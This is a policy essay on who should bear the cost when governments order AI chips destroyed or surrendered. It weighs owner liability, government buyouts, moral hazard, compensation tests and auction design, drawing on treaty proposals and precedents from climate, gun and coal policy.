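# Who Pays If AI Chips Must Be Given Up: Compensation and Financing for Mandated Decommissioning

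## What a mandatory cut in AI chips would mean and who would lose money

Some researchers who want to slow the development of artificial intelligence propose that governments require owners of AI chips to give up some of them. The chips are expensive and mostly private property, so such a rule raises the question of who bears the loss when the state ends a lawful use of property for the common good. No government has adopted such a cut, and no scheme exists to pay for one. The limited evidence comes from arms reduction, property law, economics and earlier cases in which governments bought things to close or destroy them.

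### Why the rules would target chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Most training and running of models happens in data centers, which house thousands of chips with the power and cooling they need. People in the field call this capacity compute, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) describes the current path to more capable AI as relying on amassing it.

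No sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), bases its controls on computing capacity. The controls apply to any cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common data center chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the controls would not affect nearly all individuals. Phones and laptops are a different class of hardware. Training one of the most advanced models would require linking 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the writer Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten.

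AI progress depends on better algorithms as well as more chips, but anyone can copy an algorithm, whereas chips are physical objects made in a few factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls chips the "fundamental substrate" of AI development and therefore treats tracking them as crucial. Scher and colleagues think that a site with more than 100,000 H100s, or their equivalent, is hard to hide because of its size and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth as large. Finding sites with fewer than about 100 chips may be quite difficult. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. It estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips using the chipmakers' customer records, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The group's *Additional research for Plan A* names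 easier enforcement as one advantage of limiting compute instead of algorithms.

A cut in chips would not stop AI progress by itself. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that trend continued, better algorithms would make up for the loss of half the world's chips in seven or eight months. The trend would probably slow, since researchers need chips to test their ideas, but the potential for such gains is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as hardware.

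### Ways to cut a company's holdings

Decommissioning means taking a chip permanently out of AI use by destroying it, surrendering it or disabling it. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would oversee destruction, the most final of these, and certify it. Until then, every broken or surplus chip would count as a working one. Owners who surrender chips hand them to a government or an international body, which may scrap, store or use them. The owner's loss is the same in each case, but a government that uses the chips gains something of value.

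Owners keep chips that are powered off. Inspectors can check that the chips stay off, and Plan A, the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario of a joint US-Chinese slowdown, would eventually add software letting either country halt them at any time. Owners can hope to switch the chips on again, but idle chips become obsolete as fast as chips in use, so a shutdown of several years may cost owners nearly as much as destroying the chips would.

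Governments could instead require owners to move their chips to a supervised site. Owners would keep title and use the chips remotely for permitted work, much as cloud customers do now. Or governments could let owners keep using their existing chips but forbid replacing them, so that the stock shrinks as chips fail or become outdated. Neither measure decommissions chips immediately, so the immediate loss is smaller. A ban on replacement shifts much of the harm from chip owners to the companies that expected to sell the replacements.

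### Greenblatt's proposal

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a very simple cut in which the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reached some level of capability. He offers it as an answer to people who say the two countries could never enforce a deal to slow AI because neither could check on the other. It is easy to check that a chip has been destroyed, but hard to check what a working chip is computing, since the same hardware can run a harmless service one day and train a more dangerous model the next.

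He concedes that a comprehensive deal, if the two governments carried it out well, would be better than destroying the chips, because the surviving chips could be used for safety research or ordinary economic work. Destruction is cruder, but it appeals because it requires little trust.

A mandatory cut requires a count of each country's chips. Inspectors can watch the destruction of every chip a country brings to them and still know nothing about the chips it has kept back. Supporters expect intelligence agencies to estimate the other side's total to within 5%. One critic was less sure, pointing out that two published estimates of Huawei's chip production in 2025 differ by 50%, and that an error matters more the deeper the cut. Suppose a country has 100 chips and its rival has counted 95. Destroying half of the 95 leaves the country with 52.5 chips, 5% more than the 50 intended. Destroying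 90% of them leaves 14.5, which is 45% more than the 10 intended, so a moderate cut can tolerate a less accurate count than a drastic one.

Nuclear arms reduction is the obvious precedent for a mandatory cut in AI chips, but it is a poor guide to who pays. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each phased out more than four thousand warheads. A government loses little income by scrapping warheads beyond what deterrence requires, because they produce nothing. Even an old AI chip can do useful civilian work, so scrapping it takes income from its owner, which in the United States is usually a private company with creditors and shareholders.

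Governments are a long way from agreeing to a mandatory cut in AI chips. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely and saw room only for narrower cooperation. The agreements that followed were narrow. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Their November understanding concerns weapons and does not address chip holdings (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). US rules of January 2026, which Astral Codex Ten connects with a plan to sell certain chips to China, require chipmakers to verify who their customers are and how securely those customers store the hardware, but they do not require anyone to own fewer chips.

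### Who holds a claim on one data center

An order to give up AI chips would first affect the company that operates them. That company may be a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta. A hyperscaler pays for much of its own computing capacity, and the chips at one site are a small part of its business. The operator may instead be a neocloud, a smaller company that rents out AI chips. Neoclouds often buy their chips with loans secured on the chips themselves, and they have far fewer other resources to cover the loss.

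The neocloud's lender has the right to seize and sell the chips if the neocloud stops paying. Destroying the chips removes the lender's security but leaves the debt in place. In other cases, a leasing company owns the chips and the operator pays it monthly rent. A government that compensated the owner would then be paying the leasing company, while the operator might still owe rent on the destroyed chips, depending on the lease's terms on government seizure.

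The building that houses the chips may have a different owner. A landlord who built a hall with heavy floors and industrial cooling cannot easily let it to another kind of tenant, and a lease can outlast the chips inside. The power utility may have built a substation and lines for the site, expecting years of sales. If the demand disappears, either the utility's shareholders absorb the cost or its other customers pay it through higher bills.

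Companies that rent computing capacity could also lose money. An AI developer may depend entirely on hardware it doesn't own, under a contract that promises a set amount of computing for years ahead. A single data center can involve several companies. S&P Global (2025) describes the one in Abilene, Texas, as part of Stargate, an initiative that involves the cloud company Oracle, the AI developer OpenAI and the investment group SoftBank. If an order prevents the cloud company from delivering the promised computing, the contract may either require the company to pay damages or excuse it, in which case the developer bears the loss.

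Chipmakers have a different kind of claim. Customers will want to cancel orders once a cut is in force, but chipmakers have already made commitments to their own suppliers based on those orders. The MIRI draft would also halt production wherever inspectors could not track the output. Governments could lose money as investors, too. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 436*, a newsletter on AI research, notes that countries are eager to buy relevance in AI by funding the infrastructure. A government with money in a foreign data center would lose part of its investment because of another government's decision.

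Paying one of these parties does not settle with the others. A payment to the operator may go straight to its lender, and the landlord and the utility receive none of it unless the law or a contract requires it.

### What the loss consists of

A hypothetical operator bought 100,000 AI chips two years ago at $30,000 each, or $3 billion in all, and has $2 billion of debt. It now receives an order to give up half of the chips. The price is realistic for an H100. The figure from Scher and colleagues works out to $31,250 a chip, and Astral Codex Ten gives $40,000.

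The most visible loss is the 50,000 chips, which cost $1.5 billion. They are worth less after two years of use and the arrival of better chips, and much of the dispute over compensation is about how much less. The building and the power supply also lose value, although nobody has ordered their destruction. Economists call such property a stranded asset, meaning property that loses much of its value early because a rule or a change in the market prevents its planned use. Half-empty halls and an oversized grid connection would be stranded assets, and a program that paid only for surrendered chips would not cover their lost value.

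The order leaves the operator's debt unchanged, so the amount owed per chip rises from $20,000 to $40,000, which is more than each chip cost new. If the chips are the lender's only security, their purchase price covered one and a half times the loan before the order and covers three-quarters of it afterwards. The debt doesn't add to the total loss, but it affects who bears it. If the operator manages to repay, its shareholders absorb the whole loss. If it goes bankrupt, the lender absorbs some.

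Lost earnings overlap with the value of the chips in a similar way, because a buyer pays for a chip to get its earnings. Suppose a used chip would earn $8,000 a year, after running costs, for two more years and then be worthless. Its price today would be a little under $16,000. A government that paid the owner both this price and the lost earnings would pay for the same thing twice. Earnings are also hard to predict under a general cut. If every operator gives up half its chips, computing capacity becomes scarce and the remaining chips may rent for more, so the fictional operator's income could fall by much less than half.

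Investors in cloud companies and chipmakers have paid share prices that assume future growth. If a mandatory cut ended that growth, their shares would lose far more value than the destroyed chips were worth. Few laws treat a fall in a share price as property that the state has taken, but pension funds and other shareholders would lose money, and the politicians who answer to them would face pressure. Adding the shareholders' losses to the value of the chips would count some of the same earnings twice.

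Disposal costs money too. Someone has to disconnect the chips, transport them under guard, destroy them and pay the inspectors. Owners would normally recover a little by selling parts, but the MIRI draft forbids salvaging or reselling components without special permission, so owners under those terms could not count on that income.

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, were on course in spring 2026 for about $725 billion of capital spending that year, according to Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026). The figure gives a sense of scale, but it covers buildings and other equipment as well as chips and is not an estimate of what a cut would cost.

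### Five answers to the question of who pays

1. The owners bear the loss themselves, as businesses often do when the law restricts a dangerous activity.
2. Taxpayers bear it, because the government buys the chips in order to destroy them, as in the buyout that the AI researcher David Krueger has suggested.
3. The AI industry as a whole bears it, through a levy or a common fund that compensates the companies with the most to give up.
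4. Other countries bear part of it, as the United States did when it paid for the dismantling of weapons in former Soviet states.
5. Nobody bears most of it, because the chips stay in supervised use, as the MIRI draft and Plan A would have it, or wear out and are not replaced.

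## The case for leaving the loss with the owners

If a government orders companies to give up chips and pays them nothing, their shareholders and lenders bear the loss. One argument for this is that the owners are responsible because they chose the investment. Another is that a promise to pay would encourage companies to buy chips they might soon have to give up.

### The owners chose the risk

Buyers of AI chips have had plenty of warning that governments might intervene. The US restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, so buyers knew that governments were willing to regulate the hardware. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Companies whose own leaders gave that warning had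 reason to expect that a government might act on it. Their spending grew anyway. *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (West, 2026), a submission to a US Senate committee, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centers in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier.

Owners also keep the gains if no rule ever comes. The legal economist Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, points out that changes in government policy raise the value of investments about as often as they lower it, and that the two cases call for similar treatment. Anyone who wants the state to cover the losses should therefore explain why it doesn't also tax away the windfalls. US tax law, for example, lets companies deduct the full cost of data center equipment at once, and no one asks them to return the benefit.

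The last part of the argument is that owners are not owed payment when they are made to stop endangering others. A factory that has to stop poisoning a river usually gets nothing, and US courts have often accepted this reasoning when a state uses its police power, its authority to restrict harmful uses of property. Chips are a harder case because, unlike the factory, a single data center may do only harmless work. The danger comes from the total stock of chips and from what a few developers might train on them. Under Greenblatt's proposal, a company that rents out chips for drug research could lose the same share as a company training the most advanced models. The argument is strongest against developers that own their chips and weaker against a neocloud with ordinary customers. The neocloud's claim to fair treatment is one reason for a government purchase.

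Some of the people who would lose money, such as retired teachers, had no say in the investment and signed no statement about extinction. West notes that the state pension plans of New York and Pennsylvania have invested in a $7 billion fund run by the investment firm Blue Owl, which has helped to finance data centers for Meta in Louisiana. But a pension plan holds many investments, so each member would lose only a little, while a neocloud's founders could lose everything.

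Owners might reply that they relied on the law as it stood. Kaplow considers this reasoning circular, because what investors can reasonably expect depends on whether governments pay for such losses. A government therefore cannot use those expectations to decide whether to pay.

### The campaign against an AI bailout

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that West co-directs, takes a related position. Its *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* defines a bailout as government support that prevents a company or industry from collapsing, and argues that one has already begun. Its examples include federal investment in AI companies, tax credits for data centers and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to power Microsoft's data centers. The institute wants Congress to repeal the tax subsidies and make clear that it will not rescue AI companies that fail.

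Remarks by OpenAI executives in November 2025 strengthened the campaign. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, suggested that a federal guarantee could lower the cost of financing and let the company take on more debt. Common Dreams reported that she answered "Exactly" when an interviewer asked whether this meant a federal backstop for chip investment. Gizmodo quoted Sam Altman, the chief executive, as saying that "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort." Both soon backed away from a guarantee. The following January, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter to Altman accusing OpenAI of keeping profits private while looking for ways to make the public cover its failures.

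These critics were writing about companies whose bets fail, so their position doesn't settle what a government should do after ordering the destruction of profitable chips. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 Open Markets Institute report, the lawyer Matthew Scherer writes that companies usually justify a bailout by claiming that they are too important to fail, or that they are sound businesses and innocent victims of an outside shock. He rejects both claims in the case of a burst AI bubble. But an order to destroy chips would be an outside shock, so the second claim would be much easier to make.

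The objection to bailouts does apply to a company that was already failing when the order came. If its chips had lost most of their value because customers had disappeared, refunding the purchase price would rescue shareholders from a loss the government did not cause. The AI Now Institute also calls for a temporary national moratorium on new data centers, but that would not require anyone to give up existing chips.

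### How the promise of payment changes the investment

Economists worked out the incentive problem for land before anyone raised it for chips. A landowner who knows that the state may want a plot for a highway, and will pay for any building on it, has no reason to hold off building. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, found that if the state's decision doesn't depend on how owners use the land, paying nothing is efficient and paying in full is not. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, extended the reasoning to legal changes in general, arguing that the risk of government action is in many respects like any other business risk.

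In a simple example, a company can spend 100 on chips that will return 130 if the government allows their use and nothing if it bans them. The chance of a ban is 30%. Without compensation, the company's expected return is 70% of 130, or 91. It would lose 9 on average, so it does not invest. If the government refunds the purchase price after a ban, the expected return rises by 30% of 100, to 121, and the company invests. If the government pays the full 130, the company receives 130 either way and can ignore the chance of a ban.

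| Payment after a ban | Company's expected return | Company's expected profit if it invests | Expected cost to taxpayers | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | −9 | 0 | −9 |
| Purchase price (100) | 121 | +21 | 30 | −9 |
| Full value (130) | 130 | +30 | 39 | −9 |

The combined result is the same in every row because a payment moves the loss without reducing it. But only the company in the first row has a reason to turn the project down, and if it does, nobody loses the 9. Economists call the tendency to take more risk when someone else will cover the loss moral hazard.

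Partial compensation can be enough to cause it. In this example, any payment above 30 makes the project profitable for the company. If the purchase price were refunded, the company would invest even with a 90% chance of a ban, because it would still expect to receive 103. Without compensation, it would invest only if the chance were below about 23%.

The example assumes that the ban arrives before the chips have earned anything. If the company could collect 40 first, it would expect 103 without compensation and would go ahead. Chips have short working lives and need to earn back their cost quickly, so the threat of a ban without compensation several years away may deter few purchases today. The threat matters much more for buildings and power lines, which take longer to pay off.

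Kaplow compares the investor to someone building on a flood plain. An owner who bears the flood losses builds less where floods are likely, but builds too much if the state pays for the damage. Private insurance can avoid this because an insurer can charge more for a bigger building, whereas government relief comes without a premium. If the state paid only half the loss, owners would still build too much, because they and their insurers would arrange cover for the other half and ignore the state's share.

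The same reasoning applies when the government bans a product after learning that it is harmful. The more likely the harm, the more the prospect of a ban without compensation discourages production, and Kaplow thinks it should. He would even consider making producers pay for past damage if the product was harmful all along, but if the harm starts only when circumstances change, a ban from that point is enough. AI chips mostly fit the second case, because the feared harm would come from future systems. The economic argument therefore supports refusing compensation, but it gives little support to fining companies for chips they have already bought.

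### Where the model may fail

Kaplow's case against relief depends on the change in the law being desirable, according to Adler's summary in *Legal Transitions*. If a cut in chips would be a mistake, deterring investment in advance adds to the damage, and compensation reduces it. People who doubt that AI is dangerous enough to justify a cut therefore have no reason to accept this argument against compensation.

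Another argument for compensation is that a government that pays nothing may ban chips too readily. Suppose the chips are worth 130 to their owner and a ban would prevent harm worth 50. The ban would leave society 80 worse off, but officials who look only at their own budget might still order it. Having to pay 130 would make them reconsider. Kaplow replies that officials who ignore losses they do not bear may also ignore gains they do not receive. That seems especially likely with AI, because many of the people a ban might protect live abroad or have not been born, and so cannot vote for those officials. Requiring such officials to pay could lead them to order too few bans.

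Blume and colleagues found, however, that when owners can influence the state's decision, neither full payment nor no payment is generally efficient. AI is probably such a case, because the size of the chip stock affects both the danger and the cost of a cut. Companies might build so much that no government dares to stop them. Kaplow doubts that landowners would overbuild for this reason, because they would lose more if the state acted anyway and because most regulation covers whole classes of activity, so a single owner cannot sway it. The second reason is weaker for AI, where four companies do so much of the spending. Open Markets Institute quotes David Sacks, as White House AI czar, warning in late 2025 that AI-related investment accounted for half of US economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession.

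Some economists dispute the basic result. Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, found that the compensation rule does not affect how much landowners invest. In his model, the landowners themselves authorize how much land the government acquires. Chip owners would lobby over the size of a mandatory cut but would not decide it, so his result is hard to apply to them.

Leaving the loss with owners could also stop worthwhile projects when the risk can't be insured. If the chance of a ban were 10%, the example project would return 117 on average and would be worth doing. A hyperscaler could accept the risk because its many shareholders each have only a little at stake, but a small company that a ban would bankrupt might refuse. Its lender would also want more interest. If a ban would wipe out a loan of 100, the lender would have to receive 111 when there is no ban to break even.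 With a 30% chance of a ban, the lender would need 143, more than the project could earn.

An insurer could not cover one customer's claim with another's premiums, because a general cut in chips would hit every policyholder at once. In *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, Masur and Nash (2010) ask whether private markets can spread the risk of legal change well enough to make government relief unnecessary, and note that scholars now accept relief in some settings. On this ground, a neocloud has a stronger claim to relief than the hyperscalers, whose claim is weak because they can bear the risk themselves.

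Companies will also take a no-payment rule into account only if they believe the government would keep it even when a major cloud provider faced bankruptcy. Kaplow observes that if a government keeps promising one policy and delivering another, people will eventually come to expect the second. Altman's comment about the insurer of last resort suggests that one of the largest users of computing already expected the state to step in.

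### Paying only for chips bought before a certain date

A government that wants to pay some owners without encouraging new purchases can set a cut-off date and compensate only for chips bought before it. In the example, a company deciding whether to invest after the date would again expect 91 from an investment of 100, so it would not invest. The government's possible bill would also shrink each year as the older chips wore out.

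Cash has an advantage over an exemption because the government can compensate earlier buyers and still remove their chips. Kaplow notes that governments often protect earlier investments by grandfathering them, which means letting owners carry on under the old rules. The legal economist Steven Shavell gives a reason to do so. When people have already spent money to comply with one rule, there may be less to gain from imposing a new one on them. But exempting existing chips from a cut would defeat the cut's purpose by leaving them running.

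The cut-off date for compensation has to be no later than its announcement. If a government announced in January that it would not pay for chips bought from June onward, companies would have five months to buy chips at public risk. The government would also need a rule for chips ordered before the date and delivered after it. These orders could be large, since developers and cloud companies sign contracts years ahead. A cut-off date does not remove moral hazard completely, because companies that expect a generous payment for earlier purchases have a reason to buy before any date is announced.

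### Factories that earned money by destroying waste gas

Climate policy has tested whether companies will make more of something when others pay them to destroy it. Under the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism, projects that cut greenhouse gas emissions in developing countries earned credits, which they could sell to buyers in richer countries. Some projects were at factories that made the refrigerant HCFC-22, which also produced a waste gas, HFC-23. This gas warms the climate more than ten thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Burning HFC-23 was cheap and earned a great many credits.

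Michael Wara, a legal scholar at Stanford, calculated in *Nature* in 2007 that the credits would cost their buyers about €4.7 billion, while capturing and destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. A factory could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. This gave factories a reason to produce more waste, though Wara's calculation could not show that they did.

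To limit abuse, the mechanism excluded new factories and capped credits according to each factory's past output and waste. Even so, when climate policy researcher Lambert Schneider examined the factories' monitoring data in a 2011 article in *Climate Policy*, he found two that generated less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it and more when they could. In 2015, he and Anja Kollmuss reported a stronger response under a related scheme in Russia, where factories raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn more credits by producing more of it.

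The payment for HFC-23 far exceeded the cost of making and burning it. By contrast, nobody would buy a new chip for $30,000 merely to surrender it for the same amount. But if the government paid the original price for older hardware, a dealer could buy a used chip for $16,000, hand it in for $30,000 and keep the difference. Paying no more than market value would prevent that kind of profiteering, but not the overinvestment in the earlier example, where the company buys chips because it hopes to use them and counts on compensation only if the plan fails.

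### Losses that chip companies already carry

Export controls have already cost AI chip companies billions of dollars without compensation. In April 2025, the US government stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China, a less powerful chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for H20 inventory and for supplies it had committed to buy. It also lost $2.5 billion in sales that quarter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump’s chip deal sets new pay-to-play precedent for U.S. exporters*. Its competitor AMD wrote off $800 million of inventory.

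When the government relented that summer, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from selling certain chips in China, the reverse of compensation. The Philadelphia Inquirer calculated that if those terms had applied in the quarter of the ban, Nvidia would have received about $7.1 billion for its H20s and owed the government $1.1 billion of it.

The H20 ban closed a market to Nvidia but let it keep its chips. An order to destroy chips would go further, and it would apply to companies that use them as well as those that sell them. Nvidia could also easily absorb its charge from the ban, which was about a tenth of the quarter's revenue. A neocloud would find it much harder to absorb the loss of half its chips.

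A newer rule affects data center operators more directly. Since November 19, 2026, companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil have needed US licenses to buy advanced AI chips from American manufacturers. Data centers anywhere also need a license if they provide more than a set amount of advanced computing to a company headquartered in China, and they have 90 days to get one. An operator that doesn't get one could lose a major customer for chips it has already bought.

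Bloomberg reported on November 25 that banks and funds had slowed or paused lending to data centers serving the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, further reviews or missing lenders, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes the Bloomberg report. The largest was a $6.6 billion loan for Bridge Data Centres, which the investment firm Bain Capital backs. One bank turned down a $372 million loan for another operator, Digital Halo. No one had reported a canceled deal. CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) adds that a fund withdrew from a $300 million loan for a data center in Thailand and that DayOne, ByteDance's largest data center supplier, paused its plans to sell shares in the United States. In December, banks were still considering that some borrowers might not get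 their licenses, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026).

These are mostly delays to new lending, so they are weak evidence of what it costs to lose chips already in use. But they do show private lenders responding to regulatory risk much as Kaplow would expect. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citigroup and JPMorgan added export-control terms to the Bridge loan. The terms make the borrower responsible for complying with the US rules and could let the lenders declare a default if it does not. Lenders could write similar terms for a mandatory cut in chips, and borrowers would then have to consider the risk before building.

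The episode also supports the worry about deterring useful investment. Analysts at S&P Global Ratings wrote on November 24 that operators and lenders would probably stay cautious about new projects even if Washington reversed the rule the next day. Bankers in Singapore expected loans for AI chips in Southeast Asia to slow for six to twelve months, according to Faisal.

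## The case for the government buying the chips

Supporters of a cut in AI chips expect it to protect everyone. If it does, then on one view everyone should help pay for it, including people who own no chips. A government that needs a field for a new road buys it with taxpayers' money, and supporters of a buyout would treat chips the same way. The German energy company RWE used this argument when a 2020 law required it to close coal-fired power plants early. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023) summarizes RWE's comments that it had already met its obligations under the EU's carbon market, so the extra duty to close plants was an exceptional burden.

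### Michelman's test

In 1967 the legal scholar Frank Michelman proposed a test for when a loss like this deserves payment, based on three quantities. The efficiency gain is the amount by which a measure's benefits exceed the losses it causes. The settlement cost is the time, effort and resources needed to agree on payments, including payments for similar claims that the government could not fairly treat differently. The demoralization cost is the harm from paying nothing. It covers the distress of the losers and their sympathizers, and the production society later loses because onlookers fear the same treatment.

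Michelman concluded that, on utilitarian grounds, the government should pay when the demoralization cost is higher than the settlement cost. If both are higher than the efficiency gain, it should drop the measure. Suppose a cut in chips would bring a net gain of $100 billion, settling the claims would cost $2 billion, and refusing to pay would do $10 billion of harm. The government should pay, because settling would cost less than the harm from refusing. If thousands of disputed claims pushed the settlement cost up to $15 billion, it should cut the chips without paying. The calculation leaves out the compensation itself because it only moves money from taxpayers to owners. This omission matters for a large buyout, since the taxes that fund it would discourage some work and investment.

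Michelman reasoned that a loss caused by the government would demoralize people more than a loss caused by an earthquake because people can insure against random events, but a majority that has singled them out once may do so again, and they will spend effort defending themselves. He did not claim to know that people really think this way. Kaplow compares losses caused by the government with ordinary business risk and gives this fear no special weight. Much of their disagreement depends on whether people react as Michelman supposed.

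Some of Michelman's criteria favor compensating chip owners. Their losses are easy to distinguish from everyone else's, and chips are standard products with market prices, so settling claims should be fairly cheap. He also thought the case for payment was stronger when people doubted that a measure was worthwhile, because paying shows that society believes in the benefit. Many people doubt that AI is dangerous enough to justify a cut. But he gave less weight to the claims of losers with enough political influence to have won other concessions, which counts against hyperscalers more than neoclouds.

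The demoralization cost is very hard to measure. Michelman ruled out asking the owners, who may not know how demoralized they would be and have a reason to exaggerate. Chips also complicate what to count, because if the government wants companies to buy fewer of them, investors' reluctance to buy more is hardly a cost. The harm that matters would be in other industries, if people building drug factories or power lines began to wonder whether they would have to give those up too.

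Michelman also argued, borrowing from the philosopher John Rawls, that refusing to pay can be fair if the general rule behind it works out best in the long run for each person it might affect, including the owner who goes unpaid. A hyperscaler that gains from many government policies might accept such a rule. The founder of a neocloud who loses everything in one cut has less reason to expect later gains to make up for it.

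### Krueger's buyouts and buybacks

In April 2026, David Krueger proposed getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, under an international agreement that would let countries check on one another. He suggested buyouts to compensate the companies involved and buybacks for people who hand over chips missing from the official count, perhaps at a large markup. He didn't name a price or say where the money would come from. His plan would affect far more property than Greenblatt's, because it would also shut down much of the business of companies that make advanced chips and the equipment to produce them. Several of the most important of these companies are in Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany.

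The government may have to pay a markup because a cut would make hidden chips more valuable. Suppose the holder of an undeclared chip could sell it secretly for $50,000, but there is a 20% chance that inspectors find it first, confiscate it and impose a $20,000 fine. Hiding the chip is then worth $36,000 on average (80% of $50,000, minus 20% of $20,000). The holder would refuse an offer of $16,000, the chip's price before the cut, but might accept $40,000. If the chance of discovery were 60%, hiding the chip would be worth only $8,000, and the ordinary price would be enough. Spending more on inspections can therefore reduce the markup the government has to pay.

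The markup also gives owners a reason to hide chips. Anyone who can get $16,000 for a declared chip and $40,000 for an undeclared one will be tempted to declare fewer. The government would have to complete its list of known chips, perhaps from chipmakers' sales records, before owners learned of the higher price. A state that has hidden chips for a secret military program is unlikely to give them up for money.

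It can be hard to tell whether a buyback has worked. New Zealand banned many guns in 2019 and paid owners to hand them in. Police had estimated that there were between 55,000 and 240,000 of these guns, and owners had surrendered or modified 61,332 by February 2020, according to 1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police, but cost blowout* (2020). That could be nearly all of the guns or only a quarter. Police expected to pay about NZ$120 million in compensation. They expected administration to cost up to NZ$35 million, almost twice their first estimate. In Michelman's terms, the settlement cost was nearly 30 cents for each dollar of compensation. This ratio should be much lower in a chip buyout, because each chip is worth far more than a gun and most chips belong to a few companies.

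Payment can also reduce owners' resistance. After Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power in 2011, it paid energy companies more than €2.4 billion in settlements, according to *Coal Phase-Out in Germany* (Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues, 2022). The commission that planned the coal phase-out wanted to avoid a repeat, and the energy company RWE later said it would have gone to court if the government had simply ordered its plants to close. Delay could be a bigger problem with chips than with power plants. If a judge let owners keep their chips running during a long lawsuit, the chips might be obsolete before the government won.

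### How to set a price

The simplest method is a fixed schedule with a price for each model and age of chip. Officials choose a date before anyone expected the cut, collect sale prices from around that date and publish a list. The Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997) describes how Australia did this for guns. Officials took prices from importers, wholesalers, leading retailers and advertisements in firearms magazines. Their first list covered about 340 new and used guns, and the states suggested about 200 more. A list of AI chips could be much shorter. But chips lose value quickly, so the listed prices would need to fall each month or owners would gain by waiting.

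An appraisal values each owner's property separately. The appraiser estimates what a buyer would pay for it, or forecasts its earnings and converts them to a present value. Appraisal suits a data center building or a grid connection, which has no standard price, but it is slow, and the appraiser often must rely on the owner's figures. Australia promised to compensate gun dealers for lost business as well as for their stock, but ministers did not approve a detailed formula until July 1997, less than three months before the scheme closed.

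The government can also negotiate a single sum with each owner, covering the chips, the building and a promise not to sue. Srivastav and Zaehringer warn in *The economics of coal phaseouts* (2024) that this can lead the government to overpay, because only the owner knows how little it would accept. Alberta negotiated with three large coal companies and set aside more than C$1 billion for them.

In a reverse auction, each chip owner names the price it would accept, and the government takes the lowest bids until it has enough chips. An owner that asks for too much may sell nothing, so it has a reason to ask for less.

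### An auction with five owners

Suppose five companies each own 20,000 identical chips, and the government wants to buy 60,000. The companies have different customers and power costs, so the chips are worth $8,000 each to company A, $10,000 to B, $13,000 to C, $16,000 to D and $22,000 to E. If every company bids what its chips are worth to it, the government buys from the three lowest bidders, A, B and C. It pays each of them its own bid, for a total of $620 million.

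If A, B and C guess that D will bid $16,000, they can each bid $15,500, still win, and raise the government's bill to $930 million. Scott and colleagues describe the same incentive in Germany's coal auctions, where a plant owner could earn extra by bidding just below the highest winning bid. The government could instead pay every winner the lowest losing bid, $16,000. A company would then gain nothing by inflating its bid, but the bill would be $960 million.

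Collusion costs the government more. Suppose it has set a maximum price of $30,000. The five companies secretly agree that A, B and C will bid $29,000, that D and E will bid the maximum, and that the winners will share the extra profit with the losers. The government pays $1.74 billion. D has a reason to cheat, because by bidding $28,000 it would win and receive $240 million more than its chips are worth to it. But companies that meet in one auction after another can punish a cheat, and agreeing is easier when there are few of them.

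A holdout is an owner that refuses a reasonable price because the buyer must have what it owns. If the government needs all 100,000 chips, no company can lose the auction by asking too much, so every company, including E, can demand the maximum.

| Situation | Chips bought | Worth to the sellers | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company bids its true value | 60,000 | $620 million | $620 million |
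| A, B and C guess D's bid | 60,000 | $620 million | $930 million |
| All five collude | 60,000 | $620 million | $1.74 billion |
| Government needs every chip and E holds out | 100,000 | $1.38 billion | $1.54 billion |
| Government needs every chip and all five hold out | 100,000 | $1.38 billion | $3 billion |

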